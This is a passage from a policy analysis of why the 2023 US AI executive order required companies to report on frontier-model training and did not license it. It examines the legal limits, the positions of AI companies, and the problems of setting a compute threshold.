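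The Court decided *Biden v. Nebraska* on June 30, 2023, about six weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licenses. The administration had tried to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a 2003 law that allowed the education secretary to "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. The Court struck the plan down six to three and again asked for clear authorization from Congress. When Biden signed the AI order four months later, White House lawyers had recently lost a major case in which they claimed a sweeping new power under an emergency statute.

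A licensing program under the DPA would have looked much the same. The administration would have claimed a power to forbid AI models under a 73-year-old law about defense production that no president had used for anything similar. Congress was also debating its own AI licensing bills at the time, which would have made it harder to argue that Congress had already settled the matter.

The administration would have had some good replies. A license for frontier models might have affected only about 15 companies, and the DPA gives the president wide discretion. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national security. Mehra points out that when the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries in 2018, it did not mention the doctrine. The Court had developed the doctrine in cases about agencies, so it might not have applied to executive orders. Mehra wrote only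 that such an extension was "not inconceivable."

A judge could have suspended a licensing program soon after it began, and the government could have lost its reporting rule too if it had defended both with the same broad reading of the Defense Production Act. A Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Act would also have bound later presidents during wars and pandemics. A reporting rule was much safer because Section 705 of the Act expressly mentions reports.

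### The dispute over the reporting rule

Even the reporting rule met legal objections. On February 2, 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states, led by Utah's Sean Reyes, sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter about the order. They wrote that section 4.2 made companies report on their activities and "conduct various tests based on federal regulations," which would directly regulate how companies develop models. They overstated the section, which did not separately require the tests.

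Chilson (2024) gave a House subcommittee a fuller version of the case that March in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, worked for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation of new technology. He argued that the DPA exists to increase defense production, while the order demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contracts. He also argued that regulating AI was a job for Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it. Finally, he argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, since American companies led the world in AI and the order's "ongoing" duties had no end date.

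Mehra wrote for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and relied more on the statute's wording. She conceded that section 705 is broad. But it allows the president to collect information only to carry out the DPA, and she thought the Act's purpose was to secure supplies of goods for national defense. AI was not in short supply. She suspected that the government mainly wanted the information to help design future regulations, a purpose the DPA does not mention.

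Bullock and colleagues found the main objections unconvincing. Section 705 does not require a national emergency. At most, the information may have to be relevant to national defense, and the government had already listed safe and secure AI among the technologies that could matter to national security. They also argued that a law about production can cover safety, since testing is part of making any complicated product. In 2018 Commerce had used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17, a military transport plane, and the resulting report included more than ten pages on what manufacturers spent on physical security and cybersecurity.

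They were less comfortable with the rule's duration, because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one time, while the AI rule had no end date. They also recalled that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to peacetime surveys under section 705, which he said would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned or worked in businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that Republicans' discomfort with the power predates the dispute over AI.

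The government had the better argument about the statute's text. Chilson's point about emergencies fits the history of the DPA more closely than it fits section 705. Mehra's argument about purpose is stronger, but some of the purposes she criticized, such as preventing bias and job losses, came from the order's general introduction, while section 4.2 concerned models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Mehra also accepted that a president could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to some of what section 4.2 required.

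Nobody had sued by July 2024, and no court had settled the question when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The dispute still supports the legal explanation, because the same critics would have had a far stronger case against a license. They could have argued that the DPA mentions reports, in section 705, but nowhere mentions permission to release a product.

### Changes in the law since 2025

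The Supreme Court has since rejected another president's bold use of an emergency statute, holding in *Learning Resources* on February 20, 2026, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize Trump's tariffs. Six justices agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The government had already collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

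The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. As the law firm Venable (2026) explained, only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. They said it applies to presidents who invoke emergency statutes, with no exception for matters connected to foreign affairs. The three liberal justices thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looked "more tenuous."

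The ruling leaves room for an IEEPA license on foreign sales of AI models, because the statute mentions licenses and prohibitions but never tariffs. It gives less support to the argument that the DPA authorizes licensing. The majority found that IEEPA's list of powers did not include the one Trump claimed. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also thought it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years. The ruling came too late to influence Biden's lawyers, but it suggests that they had good reason to be careful.

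The DPA has also become less dependable. Congress let most of it lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The annual defense act then extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill next extended it only to December 11, 2026, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows. That bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A licensing program that depended on Title I would have lost its legal basis during the 2025 lapse, and would lose it again after December 11, 2026, unless Congress renewed the Act.

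A longer renewal could make Title I harder to use against AI models. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the DPA to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let presidents use Title I's power over contracts only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

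## The explanation from industry: which companies wanted licensing and which did not

The White House had so little legal power over frontier models that it depended on the companies that made them. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 needed the companies' signatures, and any developer could have challenged the reporting rule in court. The government also had few people who could test a frontier model. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), the AI company Anthropic wrote that people with the skills for red-teaming worked "almost exclusively within private AI labs."

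The industry explanation is that officials chose rules that nearly all the leading companies would accept, and that most of the industry preferred promises and disclosure to having to ask permission. A licensing requirement would have divided the seven companies that signed the July commitments. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licenses, Google wanted to rely on existing agencies, and Meta wanted to keep publishing its models for anyone to download. A company that objected could have sued or stopped sharing information with the government voluntarily. Two days after Biden signed the executive order, Axios judged that the order depended largely on the goodwill of tech companies and that the companies could live with it.

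### What the companies asked for

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked the public questions about how to hold AI developers accountable, including one about licensing. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from or on behalf of organizations. Since the main companies answered the same questions by the same June deadline, their filings are the best guide to what each wanted.

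OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a license to create a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe." License holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available security, and the companies that supplied the computing power might need licenses too. OpenAI presented nearly all of this as something the government could do, and said many design questions remained open. It saw a role for voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing before release until new laws took effect. The White House announced such commitments less than six weeks later.

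Microsoft supported licensing more firmly. It asked NTIA for licensing requirements for foundation models and the companies that provided their infrastructure, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. In September, Brad Smith told Blumenthal's subcommittee that Microsoft supported the licensing regime in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework (*Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023). He called the White House commitments a strong foundation but said the country also needed laws.

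Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted NIST to advise the regulators of each industry, as the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported. Opposing a new agency did not rule out licensing, since an existing agency can issue licenses, as the FDA does for medical AI. But in practice, Google's plan would have left developers free to release frontier models, because NIST had no enforcement power and no industry regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before someone chose a use for it.

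Anthropic's position was between OpenAI's and Google's. It proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with the government before starting them, and suggested 10²⁶ operations as a plausible cut-off. Developers would describe the model's size, their safety plan and their procedures for halting the run. Once enough good testers were available, outside red-teaming would become a condition of release. Researchers would also develop a threshold for unacceptable risk. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were too weak, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators, and the safeguards needed for release would then be determined.

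Anthropic was describing a license if that someone was a government official, but the filing left that unclear and did not propose a licensing agency. In the same month Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners," according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

Biden's reporting rule looked more like Anthropic's filing than OpenAI's or Microsoft's. It used the same threshold and covered training runs that companies were still planning. But it left out the mandatory outside tests and the halt, the two parts of Anthropic's plan that could have delayed a release. Officials did not necessarily take the threshold from Anthropic, since a government that wanted to cover only models larger than any in existence might have chosen a similar figure anyway.

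IBM said in its fuller policy statement, which IT-Online reproduces, that the country should not create a licensing regime for AI, although Christina Montgomery had said at the May hearing that some AI tools might need a license. Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, also asked Congress to override state laws on the same subjects, leave enforcement to expert agencies, and not let private citizens sue.

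Meta's main interest was in open-weight models. It released the weights of Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, three days before it signed the White House commitments. It could do both because the promise to protect model weights covered only unreleased weights. In October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and accused the companies that wanted it of seeking regulatory capture.

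Business groups mostly wanted less regulation than any of these companies proposed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a voluntary framework and had "strong apprehensions" even about requiring outside audits. The best-known opponent among investors was Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that some executives were calling for regulation because it would protect them from startups and open-source competitors.

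A company's size did not reliably predict whether it wanted licensing. IBM, which opposed licensing, was far larger than OpenAI, but Florian Douetteau, who ran the much smaller software company Dataiku, welcomed Altman's proposal. Business models explain more of the difference, though not all of it. OpenAI sold access to models it kept secret, in partnership with Microsoft, while Meta and IBM favored open models. But Google and Anthropic also kept their best models secret, and neither asked for a licensing agency.

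### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

The most common objection was regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies would be able to cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. This could happen even if nobody intended it, because tests, security and lawyers cost money, and a large company can spread the cost over more revenue. If a license cost $10 million a year, for example, it would be 1 percent of a $1 billion budget but half of a $20 million one.

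Alex Ratner, a University of Washington professor and the head of the startup Snorkel AI, called Altman's argument self-serving in BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). He thought licensing would give a few large companies "state-regulated monopolies." Ratner and IBM had businesses of their own to protect, but Raji was an academic, who also thought the focus on future catastrophes distracted Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

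Supporters replied that a high threshold would spare small companies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk, said that the burden of rules for frontier models would fall on companies with vast resources. Startups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would not need licenses. Altman had made a similar point to the Senate.

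A licensing threshold would spare a startup that wants to build a medical chatbot on a small model, but one that hopes to overtake OpenAI would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI's version of the threshold would help the second startup, because it would not need a license to match models already shown to be safe. But two equally capable models can have very different safeguards, so the exemption might let a dangerous one through.

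A high threshold could also make another kind of capture more likely. The agency would deal with only a handful of companies, which would employ most of the people who understood the technology. Those companies could influence the tests and standards even if the license was expensive for them. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework included conflict-of-interest rules, but the agency would still have needed the companies' expertise.

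The threshold did not resolve the objection for Microsoft's proposed data center license. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, could easily have afforded the license. A small competitor would have needed one to host a single highly capable model, even if it had never trained a model. The rule had a real security reason, but it was also the clearest case of a licensing plan matching the commercial interests of the company proposing it.

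### Could a company get a license to publish its weights?

A license usually comes with continuing duties, such as monitoring the product and withdrawing it if it proves dangerous. A company cannot perform these duties once it has published a model's weights, so opponents feared that licensing would effectively ban the most capable open-weight models.

They thought this would be a large loss. Anyone can study an open-weight model, adapt it or run it without paying its developer for each use. IBM argued that open models improved competition and security and let a wider range of people shape the technology. Ratner pointed out that academic and open-source work had made the leading companies' products possible. Tim Sweeney, head of the game company Epic Games, objected on principle and compared a license to write code to a license to speak.

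In 2023 a high threshold would have protected open models fairly well. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula that took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold in Biden's order. But Meta was trying to catch up with the frontier, and in July 2024 it published a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a third of the threshold.

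Raising the threshold would only have postponed the conflict, because supporters of licensing worried most about highly capable open-weight models, and Meta's strategy depended on releasing them.

The White House's order put the question off by telling the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, took comments until March 27, 2024, and that July recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. This was close to what Meta and IBM wanted, although officials could have reached the same conclusion just because they had little evidence that existing open models were dangerous.

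### Would licensing help China?

Critics also argued that licensing would slow American companies while Chinese developers carried on. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument in detail to a House subcommittee in March 2024 (Thierer 2024, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). Thierer, who had served on the Chamber of Commerce's AI commission, credited America's lead to its decision in the 1990s to let internet companies innovate without asking permission, and noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American. He said that if a Chinese company had released something like ChatGPT first, it would have been a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. He wanted existing agencies and courts to deal with AI before Congress considered a "burdensome licensing regime."

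The number of large American companies does not show how much light regulation contributed to their success, because the United States also had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge domestic market. Still, a delay does real harm in a close race, and a high threshold would not reduce that harm, because the burden would fall on the companies in the lead.

The length of the delay would depend on when the review took place. If officials began after a company had finished its own tests and took 180 days, as the FDA is allowed for a first round, they could use up much of a short lead. Reviewing the model during the company's tests might add little delay, since OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Some license conditions could also help the United States. A Chinese laboratory can download an American open-weight model or steal a poorly protected one,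 and a license could require better security. Thierer's argument is therefore much stronger against slow reviews than against security requirements.

### Influence on both sides

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators who worked most closely with Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

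Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The foundation also gave RAND, Jason Matheny's organization, more than $15 million in 2023. In April, a month before Altman's testimony, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several people a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House.

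Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and denied that money motivated the organization. He said its grant to OpenAI was for safety research and gave Open Philanthropy no shares. Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or assign fellows to particular offices. Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan.

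The article shows that supporters of licensing had good access to Congress and were promoting the idea before Altman made it famous, but not that a fellow wrote the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It also cannot explain why the White House left licensing out, because the people it describes mostly favored licenses or sympathized with them.

Politico's second account, in 2024, described a loosely coordinated campaign against strict safety rules, led by IBM and Meta. It included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members told lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that such rules would give China the lead.

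Some lawmakers did change their views. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for regulation in 2023, saying that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that he would need to know what specific threat or harm a law was meant to stop. The other co-chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had spoken with IBM and its allies for months, and he called licenses for frontier AI "the wrong path." Lobbying may have persuaded both men, but Lieu's stated reason was that the danger was too poorly defined.

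The campaign against licensing had more money behind it. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. This is only a rough indication, because the figure covers lobbying on every subject and Microsoft supported licensing. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. It counted each person once per client, so the 2023 figure represents 2,136 individuals.

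Most of this evidence concerns Congress, where fellows draft bills and lobbyists visit members. Much less of it concerns the executive order, which a small group of officials wrote in private. Lieu's views also changed too late to explain the order, which Biden signed in October 2023.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. If so, people who favored licensing were close to the drafting, yet the order still required only reporting. They may have thought licensing was premature, run into the legal limits, or lost an argument with officials who worried about the industry's reaction. Choosing among these explanations would require a draft that contained a license or an official who remembered companies objecting to one, and neither is publicly known.

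At least one part of the administration was willing to go further than the business groups wanted. In March 2024 NTIA recommended that the government build its capacity to review and certify high-risk AI systems or models before release, according to Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to much less extensive measures. NTIA's report was advisory and had no legal effect, but it suggests that officials did not simply rule out whatever the industry disliked.

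### Did OpenAI and Microsoft want licenses?

It is strange that OpenAI, the maker of the most famous AI product, and Microsoft, its largest investor, asked for federal licensing and did not get it. They may not have been serious. Asking Congress for regulation makes a chief executive look responsible, and there was little risk that a divided Congress would act quickly.

Some evidence points against this. OpenAI and Microsoft repeated their request for licensing in formal filings, and Microsoft worked out a detailed plan and then supported a proposal from two senators. A license would have cost both companies money and could have delayed their products.

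But OpenAI was much less enthusiastic about rules for the products it already sold. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. That same month, when a senator asked what Congress should consider in writing AI laws, Altman (2023) began his answer in *Questions for the Record* by pointing out that many existing laws covered OpenAI's products. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans, but not licenses, for very large models. It said that the bill could slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Altman took a similar position in his Senate testimony in May 2025.

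These positions are not quite contradictory. Altman had always said that licenses should apply to future models, and a person can sincerely fear a future model while thinking that current ones need few special rules. The positions also suited OpenAI commercially, because it could call for strict regulation without accepting any immediate limit on its business. The public record cannot show which motive mattered more, but OpenAI never publicly backed a particular federal bill that would have required it to get a license for its next model.

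Microsoft came closer, since Smith supported an actual congressional plan, but the plan had no threshold or standard for approval, and he said that many important details remained. His more specific requests included the safety brakes from Microsoft's blueprint and a rule that federal contractors attest that they follow NIST's AI risk management guidance. Congress could have enacted either one without licensing frontier models.

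OpenAI and Microsoft were also poorly placed to win the support of the rest of the industry. They belonged to the same trade group as IBM, the Software Alliance, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Because its members disagreed about licensing, the group had little reason to campaign for it. OpenAI also had a small presence in Washington. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that even after years of growth, OpenAI's record lobbying budget in the first quarter of 2026 was $1 million, compared with Meta's $7.1 million.

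The executive order gave OpenAI and Microsoft part of what they had asked for, since the government would learn about large training runs and see the results of safety tests. It also avoided creating a new agency, which Google did not want, and let Meta keep publishing its models. The White House could therefore satisfy most of the leading companies without requiring licenses, but this does not show that it would have required them if all the companies had supported the idea. Google has since moved closer to the idea of a specialized regulator. It suggested in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, in June 2026, an independent body for frontier AI that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee.

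## The explanation from uncertainty: what would be licensed

According to the third explanation, the White House sensibly gathered information first because nobody in 2023 could define what required a license or supply a test for applicants to pass. Officials would have needed the definition so that developers knew whether to apply, and the test so that reviewers knew when to refuse. They would have needed both even if Congress had passed a licensing statute that year and every leading company had welcomed it.

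The wording of Biden's order supports this view. The text in the Federal Register covered models that posed a serious risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to make biological weapons, and models that could easily be modified to pose such a risk. The order did not define "substantially" or "easily", and left Commerce to turn the definition into technical conditions. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to do that.

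The tests were at an equally early stage. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, and gave the Energy Department the same time to start work on tools for measuring whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Until those existed, a regulator could not have cited an agreed test result to justify refusing a license. Guha and colleagues warned in *AI Regulatory Alignment*, a Stanford HAI policy brief published in November 2023, that it would take "months, if not years" to establish an agency, eligibility criteria and standards for pre-release testing.

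A premature license could also have done harm. If the tests missed a danger, the company could have told its customers that the government had approved the model. If the tests flagged harmless models, the agency would have blocked useful products. And a definition in a statute is hard to change. Officials could first learn from reports which capabilities were appearing and which tests detected them, and Congress could then write a better licensing law.

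### What could the government license?

A license could apply to a company, a training run, a finished model, a release or a use.

A license for companies would be the easiest to administer. Officials would examine a developer's security, staff and testing program, and then supervise the company as they supervise a bank. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework leaned toward licensing companies, although it selected them by whether they developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations. It is hard to choose the right companies without looking at their models. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT, so a rule based on market power would have missed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, cites the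 Chinese company DeepSeek as another small developer with influential models. A rule based on size could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

A license for training runs would let officials act before anyone could steal the model or use it inside the company. But the agency would have to judge a plan, because there would be no model to test. Licensing training runs would also miss dangerous models that did not need a large new one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) describes four ways that other researchers have identified to get around a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use more compute when the model answers questions.

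A license for the finished model could depend on what the model can do, which is what regulators care about most. But developers update models after approval to fix bugs and keep up with new conditions, and an update can introduce new weaknesses. Guha and colleagues ask how substantial an update must be before the developer should have to apply again. Requiring approval for every update would delay safety fixes, while requiring it for none would mean that the agency's approval soon applied to a model nobody was using. There are also many models to license. Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000, and Guha and colleagues thought that even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a registration system, which takes much less work than licensing.

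A release license would let officials examine a model just before its weights or services became public. It would not cover models that companies used only internally, and the law would have to define a release, since a company may give a model to a few testers, then to some paying customers, and only later to everyone. Guha and colleagues also doubt that officials could set a standard without knowing how people would use the model. Regulators can design crash tests because they know how cars crash, but developers do not build a foundation model for any one task. This objection is weaker against a license aimed at a few catastrophic abilities, because an agency can test whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens without foreseeing every other use.

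Licensing specific uses of AI would make the tests easier to design, because officials know what a medical scanner or a system for approving loans is supposed to do. But a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack would not apply for a license. Officials would also have to distinguish AI from older software, such as the programs that have long helped doctors make decisions.

Several licenses together would leave fewer gaps, but each would need its own definition and test.

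Guha and colleagues also questioned whether AI was the right thing to license. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemic viruses and got worrying answers, but Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and suppliers of dangerous materials. They also recalled that commentators around 2010 feared amateur biologists would create new diseases, which did not happen. The comparison with Wikipedia was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it is weaker for later ones, which gave novices in AISI's tests much more help than the internet did.

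### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Biden's order dealt with the problem of definition by using a number, 10²⁶ training operations, until Commerce could set better conditions.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 leading AI chips of 2023 about 96 days. Each chip could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its theoretical best, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40 percent of that speed. The run would use about 2.9 million chip-days, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

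For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. On the same assumptions, 30 chips could reach it in 96 days for about $140,000, which a university laboratory could perhaps afford. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a chatbot because it does not have to learn everything else. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that ran on its developers' own server. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' target for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The lower threshold would not have covered that model either, because it designed chemicals and did not work from biological sequences.

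The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about a fifth of the main threshold. Scharre, who attended a briefing before the order's release, said an official there explained that the administration wanted to exclude current models and probably cover the next generation. Training compute had been doubling every six months, so a fivefold increase, enough to reach the threshold, would take about 14 months.

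Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities, which were policymakers' real concern. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, thought the threshold could encourage companies to get similar performance from slightly less compute, particularly if they feared that the reports would expose trade secrets. Under a licensing law, companies would have had a much stronger reason to stay below the threshold, because waiting for permission is more burdensome than answering a survey. Nvidia had already redesigned its chips to fall just under the limits on exports to China. A threshold rule has partly worked if a developer stays below it by building a weaker model, but it has failed if the developer finds a more efficient way to build an equally dangerous one.

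The threshold also weakens the claim that nobody could say what to license. Officials needed a definition for the reporting rule and found one that developers could apply before training began. The definition was rough, and mistakes would have mattered more in a licensing law. Reporting a harmless model wastes some staff time, while requiring a license for it could keep it off the market for months. But the threshold determined only which models were covered, and gave officials no way to decide which of those were safe enough to release.

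### Who would review the applications?

A licensing agency would have needed people who could set criteria, judge applications, watch for violations and defend a decision to revoke a license. Guha and colleagues seriously doubted that the government could hire and keep them. One of their co-authors, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, told a House subcommittee on December 6, 2023, that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates pursued a career in public service (Ho 2023, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*).

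The government's few experts were also about to get a great deal of other work, because Biden's order contained, by Ho's count, about 150 requirements with urgent deadlines. According to Kaushik, only the Department of Health and Human Services had carried out an earlier AI order, which President Trump signed in 2019. Kaushik blamed a lack of support from senior officials, and expected Biden's order to do better because it had that support.

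Even an experienced agency can be slow. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers thought the agency might have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. At the 2023 growth rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would have more than tripled during a ten-month review.

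In his testimony, Ho complained about staffing and also opposed licensing foundation models altogether. He feared that licensing would limit development to a few well-equipped companies, hinder safety research and widen the gap between what the industry and the government knew. He said the most important accountability came from "oversight by many." He wanted Congress to require reports of actual harms, as the FDA does for medical devices, because the government lacked unbiased information about which dangers were real.

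His fears apply more to a license for all foundation models than to one for a handful of frontier models, which would not have affected most researchers. Reports of harm help a government learn from wrongful loan denials and faulty self-driving cars, but officials would get the first report about an AI-assisted pandemic too late to prevent it. Ho's evidence about staffing is stronger. Congress could have paid for a new agency in 2023, but it could not have given the agency experienced reviewers by the following year.

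### Starting with a rough license

Supporters of licensing can reply that governments often require licenses before they have good standards. The FDA began reviewing new drugs in 1938, but Congress did not require proof that they worked until 1962. Guha and colleagues note that officials often decide on export licenses case by case, based on the facts of the transaction, without a fixed score that every applicant must reach.

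Regulators also have ways to handle products that change. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe future updates in their first application, so that one approval covers a limited set of later changes. European officials have proposed "regulatory sandboxes," in which companies test new products under supervision. Guha and colleagues report that regulators learned enough from similar programs in finance to improve their rules, and suggest trying sandboxes before introducing AI licenses.

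Other regulations also use rough cut-offs. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny, although a bank does not become more dangerous the moment it passes that figure. The Institute for Law & AI made this point in comments on a draft of the California report, writing that risks rarely change sharply at a particular number in any field and that "government goes on nonetheless."

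A 2023 licensing law could therefore have started with the 10²⁶ threshold, required a few tests for catastrophic abilities, and let officials use their judgment about the results. In 1938, FDA reviewers could ask what a particular dose did to animals and patients, and doctors broadly agreed on what counted as poisoning. An AI agency would have had no comparable standard, because nobody had agreed how much help with a weapon made a chatbot too dangerous to release. Officials with that much discretion might also have refused a license for political reasons or granted one under pressure from a company. The precedents show that a rough license was possible in 2023 but give little guidance on how an agency should have judged the first application.

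### How the threshold has held up

Epoch AI believes the first model to exceed 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). That was almost two years after GPT-4 and about a month after Trump rescinded Biden's order. So, as far as outsiders know, no company released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force. The order still had some effect on larger models, because companies had to report planned or ongoing training.

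The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models. Most developers do not publish these figures. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores and checked the results against known cases, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% | Low precision |
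| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64% | Low precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150% | Speculative |

OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. If these estimates are right, a threshold meant to catch the generation after GPT-4 would have missed both models. Epoch AI counted only the final training run and expected OpenAI to return to larger ones, so compute still mattered. But the example supports Scharre's description of compute as a crude proxy.

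A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a lower forecast of 81 by the end of 2028, but warns that the growing number could strain the government's ability to enforce its rules.

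*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold over time, so that only a few companies need authorization to train, and only once or twice a year. This would keep licensing manageable, but it would also exempt models that had needed a license the year before. Exempting them makes sense if the main worry is unknown abilities at the frontier, but much less sense if the worry is biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one.

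Training runs have become faster too. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that the largest data center could complete that many in a month. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about a week. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to less than a day. An agency that learned of a run only when it started would have little time to intervene.

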